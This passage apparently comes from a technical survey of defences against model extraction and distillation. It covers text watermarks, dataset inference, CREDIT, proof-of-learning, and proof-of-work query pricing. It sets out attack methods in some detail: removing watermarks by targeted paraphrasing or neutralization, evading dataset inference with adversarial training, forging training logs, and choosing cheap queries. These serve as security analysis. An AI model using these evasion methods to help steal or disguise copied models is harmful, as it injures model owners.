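| SynthID-Text, $n=1$ | 3,000 | $1 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SynthID-Text, $n=2$ | 30,000 | $2 \times 10^{-28}$ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Plain paraphrasing removed the weaker marks but left the two strongest clearly detectable. Targeted paraphrasing removed every mark. Neutralization was the most attractive option for an attacker, because the student performed about as well as one with its watermark intact.

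Neutralization may not remove KGW marks as thoroughly as Pan and colleagues conclude. In their tests with $n=1$, the p-value fell from 0.08 at 1,000 tokens to 0.03 at 2,000 and 0.01 at 3,000. If that trend continued, an owner with 10,000 or 20,000 tokens might still find the mark, and collecting that much text from a public service is easy. The bias also remains in the student's parameters, and someone with access to them could presumably detect it.

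Some distillers have the teacher grade answers, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing, and a grade contains no text to watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the watermark in the scores instead. Students trained on these scores picked up a recognizable habit in the form of their answers and in how they solved problems. The watermark was still detectable after further training, but attacks designed to remove it weakened it more. Its survival is encouraging for owners because distillers often continue with reinforcement learning, though a determined attacker would presumably use one of those attacks.

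### Do accuracy and state apply?

In their 2022 table of defenses, Dziedzic and colleagues mark watermarking "not applicable" under both accuracy and state, but in the text they call reactive defenses stateless. Both descriptions fit the original trigger images, which have no downside for honest users and require no information about them, but later designs are harder to classify.

Other reactive methods also affect the answers. *CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the protected model's internal features, then measures how much a suspect model's features reveal about them. The noise sets an upper limit on this measure, which is used to derive a test with provable limits on its error rates. Stronger noise makes the protected model less useful, so the owner has to balance its accuracy against the strength of the proof.

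| Method | Accuracy for honest users | Records about users |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger images | Preserved in practice | None |
| Entangled watermarks | Slightly lower, with no set limit | None |
| DAWN | Bounded by the share of wrong answers | Triggers for each client |
| Text watermarks | Wording altered slightly | None needed |
| CREDIT | Lower as the noise increases | None |

Entangled watermarks leave the owner offering a less accurate model than they could have, and customers have no reason to care at which stage the accuracy was lost. Accuracy could still count as "preserved" in the literal sense that users get the offered model's answers unchanged.

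DAWN is bounded only in the weaker sense, because the provider limits how many answers are wrong but not how wrong each one is. The provider also has to store every client's triggers, which would take up to a few terabytes for a million clients. These records never affect later answers, so DAWN answers queries statelessly. But they contain customers' images, whereas proof of work needs only one number per user. The provider could use those images to accuse a customer of theft years later.

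### A "watermark" meant to prevent copying

Wang, Wu and Huang (2024), in *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking*, use the word for something quite different. Their service adds a faint random pattern $w$ to each image it receives, and then classifies the altered image. A small network generates the pattern from the image and some random numbers. The provider trains this network and fine-tunes the victim model to maximize

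$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{in}}} \log P(y \mid x+w) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{out}}} \text{KL}\big(V(x)\,\Vert\,V(x+w)\big).$$

The left-hand term keeps answers correct for in-distribution images. The other term makes the pattern change the answers to out-of-distribution images as much as possible. In that term, $V$ is the victim's probability vector and KL measures how far apart two such vectors are.

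On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the victim's accuracy from 94.9% to 94.3% and the accuracy of a data-free attacker's copy from 87.4% to 46.6%. An attacker who trained ten stand-in models to estimate the patterns raised the copy's accuracy to 52.7%. When the service returned only labels, a different data-free attack produced a copy with 73.9% accuracy, compared with 84.7% without the defense.

Wang and colleagues call their method active, and it also fits the definition used here, since it changes answers to spoil the copy and gives the owner nothing to look for in a suspect model. Like adaptive misinformation, it assumes that attackers send out-of-distribution images, so it does little against a competitor who has in-distribution images.

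## Reactive defenses: proving ownership from training data and training logs

A model owner who never planted a watermark can still have evidence of theft. The owner has the private training data and may have kept a log of the training, while an extraction attacker usually has neither. Dataset inference relies on the data, and proof of learning relies on the log. The log is much less useful against extraction than against someone who copies the model file.

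### Traces of the training data

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) is based on the idea that every copy of a model contains some knowledge of the original training data, however the thief made it. Training pushes a classifier's decision boundary, where its label changes, away from the training examples. A cat photograph from the training data should therefore have to be altered more than a new one before the model stops labeling it "cat". A copy should inherit some of this extra distance.

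A very simple classifier shows where the distance comes from. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, a part that reveals the label, and a list $z$ of $D$ random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$ that have nothing to do with the label. After one pass over $m$ training examples, the classifier's weights for the random part are

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i z_i.$$

The random part then adds $y\,(w \cdot z)$ to an input's margin, which measures how far the input lies on the correct side of the boundary. This term averages zero for a fresh input. For a training input $j$, the sum includes the input itself, which contributes $y_j^2\, z_j \cdot z_j = \lVert z_j \rVert^2$. The margin of training inputs is therefore larger by $D\sigma^2$ on average.

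The gap is hard to see in any single input. With 50,000 training examples and 900 random numbers per input, the ordinary variation in the margin is more than seven times as large as the gap, so a guess about whether one input was in the training set would be right only 53% of the time. Averaging over many inputs reduces the variation, and with the whole training set the owner would almost always be right.

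### Measuring distance and testing for theft

Neural networks have no simple formula for the distance to the decision boundary, so Maini and colleagues estimate it in one of two ways. If the owner can see the suspect model's weights, the MinGD method uses them to search for the smallest change to an image that would make the model assign it to each of the other classes. It measures each change in three ways, which gives 30 numbers per image for ten classes.

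Blind Walk needs only the suspect model's labels. It starts from an image and keeps adding noise in one random direction until the label changes. Thirty walks from each image again give 30 distances. Testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries, but Blind Walk often worked better than MinGD, perhaps because it measures typical distances instead of the shortest one.

The owner then trains a small network, the regressor, to turn the 30 numbers into a single score. Its training examples are distances in the owner's own model, some for private training images and some for public images that the model never saw. It learns to give private images low scores and public ones high scores. To test a suspect model, the owner measures the distances there, calculates the scores for $n$ images of each kind, and compares the averages:

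$$t = \frac{\bar c_{\text{public}} - \bar c_{\text{private}}}{\sqrt{(s^2_{\text{public}} + s^2_{\text{private}})/n}}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average score and $s^2$ the variance for each kind of image. A large $t$ gives a small p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the suspect model treated both kinds alike. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, the test classifies the model as stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and does not prove that the model is independent.

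The table shows results from Blind Walk with only ten private images. The gap is the difference between the two average scores.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 gap | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own model | 1.82 | $10^{-42}$ | 1.97 | $10^{-44}$ |
| Owner's model after further training | 1.84 | $10^{-27}$ | 1.42 | $10^{-10}$ |
| Copy extracted with full probabilities | 1.05 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.18 | 0.1 |
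| Copy extracted with labels only | 1.01 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Independent model | −0.40 | 0.68 | −1.79 | 1 |

In most of the attacks tested, fewer than 50 private images gave a p-value below 1%, hence the paper's claim of more than 99% confidence. The evidence was much stronger for copied weights than for extracted models. On CIFAR-100, ten images weren't enough to identify either extracted copy from its labels, though with access to the weights the p-value fell to about 1%. Maini and colleagues expected weaker evidence for extracted models, because an attacker who uses the victim model only to label other images learns less about its training data.

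The method doesn't change the owner's model or require records about customers, so the 2022 table's "not applicable" entries for accuracy and state are fair. It can also test for copies of a model that has been in service for years.

### Innocent models that look stolen

"More than 99% confidence" means that the test would flag an independently trained model as stolen less than 1% of the time, provided the test's assumptions hold. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* that the real rate could be far higher. In the original experiments, the independent model had trained on the same public images that the owner used for comparison. This overlap probably explains the negative gaps in the table, and it made the model look clearly not stolen. Real competitors are unlikely to have trained on exactly those images.

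For a fairer test, they split the CIFAR training set in half and trained the owner's model on one half and an innocent rival's model on the other. They kept the same public images and again used ten private images.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 gap | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 87% | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ | 1.80 | $10^{-30}$ |
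| Innocent rival's, other half of the data | 87% | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Innocent, trained on the public images | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the ownership test wrongly flagged the innocent rival's model as stolen with very high confidence. Revealing more private images increased that confidence. Neither a larger regressor nor more varied data for training it solved the problem.

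Szyller and colleagues conclude that models trained on similar data are too similar for the test to tell apart. But the rival model was trained on neither the owner's images nor the public ones, so there is no obvious reason for it to treat them differently. If both sets were random samples from one source, and the regressor hadn't learned the particular images, the two sets would get similar scores on average for a model that wasn't stolen. Presumably at least one of these conditions did not hold.

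An owner could meet both requirements by setting aside a random part of the private data before training and using separate images for the regressor and the final test. This should keep false accusations near the stated rate. But an owner who has already trained on all the private data can't do this, so the method would lose much of its appeal for models already in service.

The simple classifier gives another reason for caution. Its near-perfect result assumed that the owner would reveal the whole training set. If the owner reveals only $k$ of the $m$ examples, Szyller and colleagues calculate the chance of accusing an innocent model as

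$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the earlier figures of $D = 900$ and $m = 50{,}000$, revealing 50 examples gives a 37% chance of a false accusation. Neural networks can memorize far more than this classifier, so the figure doesn't carry over to them, but the simple case offers little support for a test with 50 points.

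### Evasion, privacy and language models

A thief can also train a copy to hide the traces. Szyller and colleagues used adversarial training, which replaces each training image with a slightly altered version chosen to mislead the model. The model learns to resist small changes, so the distances that Blind Walk measures no longer reveal which images were private. When the thief had stolen the entire CIFAR-10 training set, testing the copy gave a p-value of 0.15, and having Blind Walk move further from each image didn't help the owner.

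The evasion lowered the accuracy of the thief's model from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. These are large losses, though newer adversarial training methods reduce accuracy less. Szyller and colleagues expect the same evasion to work for extracted copies, but they tested it only on stolen data, which should leave the strongest traces.

The test also reveals private data to the suspect. Blind Walk sends around 300 altered versions of each image to the suspect's service, which could be unacceptable for a hospital's scans. Cryptography can hide the images from the service, but only if the suspect installs the necessary software. A thief might also notice hundreds of queries moving away from the same image and return false labels.

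If a rival medical company used the victim model only to label its own scans, its copy would probably contain only faint traces of the owner's data. An honest competitor in the same field might have scans very similar to the owner's, so a test sensitive enough to detect the copy could also flag the competitor's model.

Researchers have extended dataset inference to language models. A 2024 method by Maini, Jia, Papernot and Dziedzic tests whether a developer trained on a particular dataset, and a 2025 paper uses synthetic data to make such tests possible after training. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) cites both and, as its title suggests, tries to avoid the need for data kept out of training.

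Finding out whether a developer used a dataset is useful to authors and publishers, but a victim of distillation needs to know whether another model learned from its model's answers. Evidence that both models trained on the same web pages wouldn't show this, because language models learn largely from public text, which competitors also use.

### CREDIT: a test with proved error limits

Dataset inference has no proved limit on false accusations for realistic neural networks. Shen and colleagues designed CREDIT, which adds noise to the protected model's internal features, to provide one. The owner runs the protected model and the suspect on the same inputs and estimates the mutual information between their features:

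$$I(U;V) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}\right]$$

Here $U$ stands for the suspect's features and $V$ for the protected model's. The result is zero if knowing one says nothing about the other, and it grows as they become more closely related. The noise sets an upper limit on it:

$$I(U;V) \le \beta = \frac{n\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of inputs, $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between the features of two neighboring inputs, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Doubling the noise cuts the limit to a quarter. But the limit applies to copies and innocent models alike, so the owner still needs a threshold below it to tell them apart. Shen and colleagues use

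$$\tau = \beta\left[1 - \rho\, e^{-Q\beta/(\eta\, d\, |\mathcal{V}|)}\right],$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries the thief could have made, $d$ is the number of features, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of test inputs, and $\rho$ and $\eta$ are constants between 0 and 1. The more queries a thief made, the more the copy should resemble the original, so the threshold rises toward $\beta$. The owner has to estimate $Q$, because nobody can be sure how many accounts a thief used.

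The chance of falsely accusing an innocent model is then at most

$$e^{-2|\mathcal{V}|\tau^2/C^2},$$

where $C$ limits how much any one input can change the estimate. A similar formula limits the chance of missing a copy, based on how far its true mutual information lies above the threshold.

In tests on CIFAR-10, CREDIT gave every extracted copy a higher score than every independent model, for all four types of network. The competing watermarks and fingerprints (tests of a model's natural behavior) ranked a randomly chosen copy above a randomly chosen independent model only 41% to 80% of the time. CREDIT lowered the accuracy of eight protected image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, and each check took about 22 seconds.

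The guarantee against false accusations assumes that an innocent model's features share no information with the protected model's, because its formula depends on the distance between the threshold and zero. But two good classifiers for the same task always share some information. If both almost always recognize which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to, their features share at least about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, even if the models were developed independently. The guarantee therefore doesn't establish that an innocent competitor will fall below the threshold, which has to be tested experimentally.

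Shen and colleagues also define independent models as ones trained from scratch on unrelated datasets. This excludes models that competitors trained legitimately on similar data, which caused problems for dataset inference. And the owner needs the suspect model's internal features, which an ordinary prediction service doesn't return.

### Proof of learning: keeping a log

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, have the owner prove that they did the work of training. Networks usually learn through thousands of small steps of the form

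$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(W_t; B_t),$$

where $W_t$ is the list of weights at step $t$, $B_t$ is a small batch of training examples, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, now sets the size of the step. The owner's log contains four kinds of record:

1. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved every $k$ steps.
2. The order of the data, meaning which examples went into each batch.
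3. Hashes of those examples, so that the owner can't replace them later.
4. Settings, such as the learning rate, the design of the network and the method for choosing its random starting weights.

The owner encrypts and signs the log, then publishes a time-stamped record of it. In a dispute, a verifier loads a checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps with the same data and settings, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the next checkpoint. The verifier accepts the update if

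$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because hardware and low-level software introduce tiny random differences that build up. When Jia and colleagues repeated a whole CIFAR-10 training run with the same data order and starting weights, the final weights were almost as far from the originals as those of an unrelated model. After a single repeated step, the difference was only about a thousandth as large. Verifiers must therefore check the log in short pieces.

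To save time, the verifier repeats only the few largest updates in each epoch (a full pass through the training data). Someone who has stolen the final weights could join two genuine logs, one from a new training run that took little compute and one from a run that started from the stolen weights. The join would appear as one enormous update. Checking one random update per epoch would probably miss it, but checking the largest would find it.

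The verifier also checks that the starting weights look random, because a thief could otherwise claim that stolen weights were the random starting point. A CIFAR-10 network's weights failed this check after an average of seven training steps. Owners who start from an existing model must provide a log for that model too.

### What the log costs

Keeping the log involves a trade-off between storage and computing time. For CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues trained a network with about 270,000 weights (roughly 1.1 megabytes) for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. The table shows the storage and computing time needed if the verifier repeats five updates per epoch.

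| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Share of training to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 1.3% |
| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 13% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 50% |
| 78 | 1,000 | 1.1 GB | 100% |

Many developers already save a checkpoint after every epoch, so a log with only those checkpoints would take no extra storage. But each interval between checkpoints would then span a full epoch, so repeating even one interval per epoch would mean repeating the entire training. Saving weights at half precision halves the storage.

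These amounts are manageable for a small image classifier. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at half precision, so 1,000 checkpoints would need 140 terabytes, and repeating even a small share of its training would be expensive. The review *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof of learning for large models as an unsolved problem.

The verifier also needs the data for every step it repeats. Jia and colleagues give the expected share of the training set that it will see as

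$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qk}{S}\right)^{E},$$

where $q$ is the number of updates checked per epoch, $S$ is the number of steps per epoch and $E$ is the number of epochs. Even in the cheapest row of the table, that comes to 92%. An owner who could settle a dispute through dataset inference by revealing 50 images might have to show nearly all of them here, though to a trusted verifier and not to the suspect.

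### Forged logs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as honest training, but they couldn't prove it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon showed how to forge one in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The forger invents checkpoints on a path from random starting weights to the stolen ones, then alters training images so that the steps between checkpoints appear valid.

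In the practical version, neighboring checkpoints are very close together, and the altered images barely change the weights. When the verifier repeats an update, the resulting weights are within the tolerance of the next checkpoint, so the update passes.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only with a loose tolerance and long gaps between checkpoints, conditions the verifier could forbid. But they also found a much easier forgery, in which the forger writes down a learning rate close to zero instead of altering images.

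Suppose the starting weights are at a distance of 1 from the stolen ones and the tolerance is 0.008. The forger places 1,000 checkpoints along a straight line between them, each 0.001 from the next, which takes almost no computation. The forger also sets the learning rate close to zero, so the weights barely change when the verifier repeats a training step, whatever the data. Each result is about 0.001 from the next checkpoint, within the tolerance, so the forgery passes even if the verifier checks every update.

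Their other forgery exploits the rule of checking the largest updates. If the verifier checks five per epoch, the forger makes five genuine updates in each epoch with a huge learning rate and invents the rest. The genuine updates are the largest, so the verifier checks only those, and they pass. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this problem and suggested checking some random updates as well.

Fang and colleagues proposed making the tolerance depend on the size of the update. If $g$ is the logged change in the weights and $g'$ is the change the verifier gets by repeating the steps, the update passes only if

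$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \min\big(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert g'\rVert\big).$$

In the example, $g$ has length 0.001 and $g'$ is close to zero, so the difference is too large and the forgery fails. With $\alpha = 1$, the two changes must also point within 60 degrees of each other. Fang and colleagues report that this rule stopped every attack known at the time. But it can catch a forged update only if the verifier checks that update, so the verifier must still keep the forger from predicting which updates it will check.

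No one could prove that the repaired method was secure. A proof would have to show that knowing a network's final weights doesn't help anyone find a genuine sequence of training steps that reaches them with little compute, and researchers don't understand training well enough to show this. The evidence so far is encouraging. Fang and colleagues tried to steer a new network toward stolen weights by choosing its training images, but no single image moved it closer.

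Later work has tried to make training logs harder to forge. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adds checks that take little enough compute to run on every part of a log. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removes much of the random variation between machines that makes the tolerance necessary. According to the same paper, one earlier repair works only for supervised learning and assumes that models briefly overfit their latest data, which may not always be true.

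*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) tries to make honest training the most profitable choice. Checking an honest log took 6.1% of the training time. The approach suits people who earn money by training models for others, but someone who already has a valuable stolen model may have different incentives. *OVIG* (2026) later proposed a method for verifying training based on gradient signals.

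A forged log could also interfere with evidence about training data. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) uses Jia and colleagues' definition, under which a log is valid if the verifier can repeat each step within the tolerance. In principle, two logs with different data could end at the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that the model would then seem both to have trained on certain examples and not to have. A thief accused through dataset inference might produce such a log to deny having used the owner's data.

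### A thief with an honest log

An extraction attacker can keep a training log that passes verification at every step without forging anything, because they really do train the copy. They start from random weights and use their own images, with the victim model's answers as labels. The log correctly proves that they did the computation that produced the copy's weights, but it doesn't show whose work produced the knowledge in the labels.

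Jia and colleagues acknowledge near the end of their paper that proof of learning can't connect a model to a copy made by extraction. The table below compares this case with others.

| What the suspect did | Suspect's log | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the weights | None, or a forgery | The owner trained these weights |
| Copied the weights and trained them further | Genuine only after the theft | The suspect can't account for the starting weights |
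| Extracted a copy through queries | Genuine | Both sides trained their own models |
| Trained independently | Genuine | Both sides trained their own models |

Proof of learning can help in the first two cases if the verifier can recognize forgeries. It can't distinguish an extracted copy from an innocent model. An earlier date on the owner's log doesn't prove extraction, because an honest competitor's log would also be dated later than the owner's. Proof of learning is a defense against theft of the model file, although the 2022 table lists it among reactive defenses against extraction.

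If a thief with a genuine training log accused the owner of copying their model, the owner could refute the claim with an earlier time-stamped log. An owner who kept no log would need other evidence, such as records showing when the service first went online.

The thief's training log could be evidence of theft if it included the training labels. A judge could run the owner's model on the same images and compare its outputs with those labels. If thousands of logged probability vectors matched the owner's to five decimal places, the match could not be a coincidence. Matching class labels alone would be weaker evidence, except where both were wrong. Jia and colleagues don't propose this test. A careful thief could evade it by rounding the probabilities, relabeling the images with the finished copy or claiming never to have kept a log.

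Ownership is also difficult to prove for distilled language models because a distiller usually starts from an existing open model, so a complete chain of proof would need that model's training log as well. If its developer never published one, neither honest nor dishonest users of the model could provide it.

### Access, a judge and a copy in use

These methods need different levels of access to the suspect model. Dataset inference can work through an ordinary service that returns labels. CREDIT needs internal features, and proof of learning needs the weights, since the owner must show that the disputed model is the one in the log. A suspect has little reason to hand over features or weights without a court order.

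The judge must also check that the owner's claim is honest. A dishonest claimant could collect the public data a competitor trained on, call it private, and use dataset inference to "prove" a theft. To rule this out, the judge would need evidence that the claimant had the data first and that the competitor couldn't have obtained it elsewhere. CREDIT has a similar problem because mutual information is symmetric, so a high score doesn't show which model came first. A thief could add noise to the copy and run the same test against the original.

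Even if a test reliably shows that a model contains traces of someone's data, a judge might still have to decide whether using that data broke a law or a contract. Maini and colleagues assume a neutral arbitrator, such as a court, and cite a 2020 paper for the claim that model stealing may fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set the tolerance and the number of updates to check.

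A thief can avoid all of this by keeping the copy private. If a bank extracts a competitor's fraud detector and runs it only on its own transactions, the competitor has no public service to query and would probably never know which model to test.

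## Proactive defenses: making users do work before they get an answer

An extractor can keep the copied model private, so the provider has good reason to make extraction harder while the queries are still coming in. Proactive defenses make users spend computing time, waiting time, storage or money on each answer, and the provider tries to set the amount so that the burden falls mostly on extractors.

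### From junk mail to HashCash

The idea began as a way to fight spam. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders compute a moderately hard function for each message. Ten seconds of computing is a trivial burden for one email, but it would limit a spammer to about 8,600 messages a day per computer. In the version Abadi describes in *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions*, people the recipient has already agreed to hear from don't have to do the computation.

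The University of San Francisco lecture slides *CS686 BigData L15* (2017) list three requirements for such a function. It must be moderately easy to compute, its results must be easy to check, and computing a thousand results must take about a thousand times as much work as computing one.

HashCash, which Back (1997) announced in *hash cash postage implementation*, meets these requirements with a hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string of bits. In the version suited to a prediction service, the service sends the user a string $S$, and the user has to find a suffix $X$ such that the hash of the combined string $SX$ starts with $k$ zero bits. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the user tries one suffix after another. Each bit is zero half the time, so a try succeeds with probability $2^{-k}$, and the search takes $2^k$ tries on average. The service can check the solution with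 one hash.

At a million hashes a second, a puzzle with $k = 20$ takes about a second on average, and one with $k = 30$ takes about 18 minutes. About one search in 20 takes more than three times the average. This variation evens out for a customer who solves hundreds of puzzles, but a customer who needs a single answer quickly may have to wait much longer than average.

Dziedzic and colleagues had to modify HashCash so that the provider could increase the work in smaller steps. The original program counted zeros in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so every additional zero made the search 16 times as long. Five zeros usually took under a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven as long as 511 seconds. The modified version counts zeros in single bits, so each additional zero only doubles the work.

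### Measuring how much a query reveals

Dziedzic and colleagues make the puzzles harder for users whose queries reveal more about the private training data, because if everyone got the same puzzle, honest customers would lose as much time per query as attackers. Their measure of what queries reveal comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about any single record in a dataset.

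The provider splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. There were 250 teachers for handwritten digits and house numbers and 50 for CIFAR-10. Every teacher votes on every query. Each training image influences only one vote, so no single image can have mattered much if nearly all the teachers agree. If the vote is close, one image might have decided it, and the answer reveals more about the training data.

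To measure closeness, imagine adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each class's vote count. The chance that the winning class $i^*$ would lose is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \text{erfc}\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$ and erfc, the complementary error function, falls quickly toward zero as the margin grows. For CIFAR-10, $\sigma$ was 2. If 30 teachers vote for "cat" and 20 for "dog", the chance is about 0.02%. At 26 to 24 it is about 24%, and the query gets a much higher privacy cost.

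The service then handles each batch of queries as follows:

1. It adds the batch's privacy cost to the user's running total.
2. It predicts, from records of honest customers, what an honest total would be after the same number of queries.
3. It takes the gap $x$ between the two totals and sets the puzzle time to $a^x$, with $a = 1.0075$.
4. It converts that time into a number of zero bits, using measurements of how long puzzles take to solve.
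5. Once the user has solved the puzzle, it returns the answer of the original model. The teachers only set the price.

The work grows exponentially with the gap, so a gap of 100 multiplies it by about 2, a gap of 500 by about 42, and a gap of 1,000 by about 1,760. Because the method uses the absolute size of the gap, a customer whose images are unusually easy for the teachers also gets harder puzzles. This is probably why the Jacobian attack on the digit model took slightly longer than an honest customer, even though it revealed slightly less.

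### The measured times

The table shows how long the queries took with and without puzzles, and how accurate a copy trained on the answers was. For the honest customer, the last column shows how accurate a copy would have been if trained on those answers.

| Victim's task | User | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Honest customer | 10,000 | 74 | 84 | 98.4% |
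| Digits | Knockoff Nets | 10,000 | 74 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | Honest customer | 24,000 | 833 | 859 | 95.6% |
| House numbers | MixMatch | 8,000 | 278 | 286 | 97.2% |
| House numbers | Knockoff Nets | 24,000 | 833 | 33,413 | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest customer | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian | 9,000 | 148 | 200 | 30.5% |
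| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 9,000 | 148 | 23,921 | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | DataFree | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2% |

On CIFAR-10, 9,000 queries took the Knockoff Nets attacker 6.6 hours instead of 2.5 minutes, while the honest customer waited an extra 34 seconds.

In absolute terms, though, the added work was small. The copy with 87.8% accuracy took 24 hours, and a company that wants a rival's model can probably spare a computer for a day. DataFree, the attack without real images, took 34 days instead of just under four, only nine times as long. On images of house numbers, it took about five times as long as before.

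These times are much shorter than the formula predicts. After 9,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the Knockoff Nets attacker's total was 4,437 above the honest customer's. If $a^x$ is a time in seconds, the last puzzle alone should have taken about eight million years. The paper doesn't explain why the times are so short, but a cap on puzzle difficulty would. If users sent their queries in batches of 1,000, the Knockoff Nets times on digits and CIFAR-10 would fit a cap of about 50 minutes per puzzle. Under such a cap, the solving time stops growing exponentially after the first few batches. Each answer then takes about three seconds, a delay an attacker can plan for.

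### Attackers with in-domain images

The defense added little time to MixMatch attacks. On CIFAR-10, it increased the query time from 132 to 163 seconds, and the copy reached 91.7% accuracy. In a second set of experiments with a different measure of cost, a copy of a digit classifier reached 98.0% accuracy with only 100 queries, and the puzzles increased the query time from 0.69 to 0.97 seconds.

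The puzzles stay easy for a MixMatch attacker because it sends random in-distribution images, just as the provider expects an honest customer to do. A rival medical company with its own unlabeled scans would therefore have to do about as much computation as a hospital.

Dziedzic and colleagues found that no attacker learned more for a given privacy cost than a user with in-distribution data. They mean this as reassurance, but it also means that the most effective way to copy the model requires the least work. On house numbers, the honest customer's queries had half the privacy cost of the Knockoff Nets attacker's and trained a better copy. The privacy cost measures how much an answer reveals about the training images, not how useful it is for training a copy. In practice it mostly detects unfamiliar images, so proof of work, like VarDetect and adaptive misinformation, is weak against attackers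 who have in-distribution data.

The defense can also slow down honest customers whose images are a little unusual. The simulated customer and the baseline used the same kind of data, so the gap between their privacy costs stayed small. If a real customer's CIFAR-10 queries had a privacy cost 5% above the baseline, the gap would grow with every query, and the puzzle time would grow exponentially with the gap. Without a maximum difficulty, this customer would face a puzzle of about 3 seconds after 1,000 queries, 3 minutes after 5,000, and more than 3 hours after 9,000.

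A new scanner or a different mix of patients could easily produce a difference of 5%. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting upper and lower bounds for honest customers' totals if customers differ substantially. That would help, though attackers could also operate within those bounds.

### Attackers who try to keep the price down

An attacker who knows about the puzzles will look for cheap queries. Dziedzic and colleagues tested three ways of doing this.

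EntropyRev reverses ordinary active learning and sends the images about which the half-trained copy is most certain, in the hope that the teachers will agree about them too. With in-distribution images, the privacy cost fell, but so did the copy's accuracy in most cases. With unrelated images it was a poor choice. On digits, the attacker needed 58,078 seconds to get a copy with 91.0% accuracy, while an ordinary Knockoff Nets attacker needed 42,513 seconds for 98.7%. (All the times for adaptive attacks come from the second set of experiments, where the nearest training images voted in place of the teachers.)

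WorstCase is much stronger because it assumes that the attacker knows the exact privacy cost of each image before sending it. In-distribution images differ so little in cost that the knowledge was of little use. With unrelated images it helped more:

| Victim's task | Knockoff Nets: seconds | Copy's accuracy | WorstCase: seconds | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 42,513 | 98.7% | 24,474 | 95.3% |
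| House numbers | 247,506 | 92.5% | 254 | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 290,377 | 87.8% | 139,208 | 70.5% |

On digits and CIFAR-10, the attacker saved around half the time but got a worse copy. On house numbers, the attacker finished slightly faster than an honest customer, who needed 257 seconds. That would be a serious failure of the defense, but it may be a mistake in the table, because the Jacobian attack had a lower privacy cost in the same test and still took 5,121 seconds.

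A real attacker would find it hard to know a query's privacy cost in advance. If the service returned probabilities, the attacker could use them to estimate that cost, but only after doing the work required to get the answer. This is one reason to prefer the teachers to simpler measures, such as how evenly the model's own probabilities are spread. Those take very little computation, but the attacker can compute them too, while the privacy cost depends on training data that only the provider has.

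In the third method, the attacker sends mostly unrelated images, with occasional runs of in-distribution ones to slow the rise in total privacy cost. This gave a lower privacy cost and a better copy than CopyCat, which sends only unrelated images, but a clearly worse copy than random in-distribution images did. The method can therefore help attackers with a few in-distribution images lower their privacy cost somewhat, but attackers with many don't need it.

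### Faster computers

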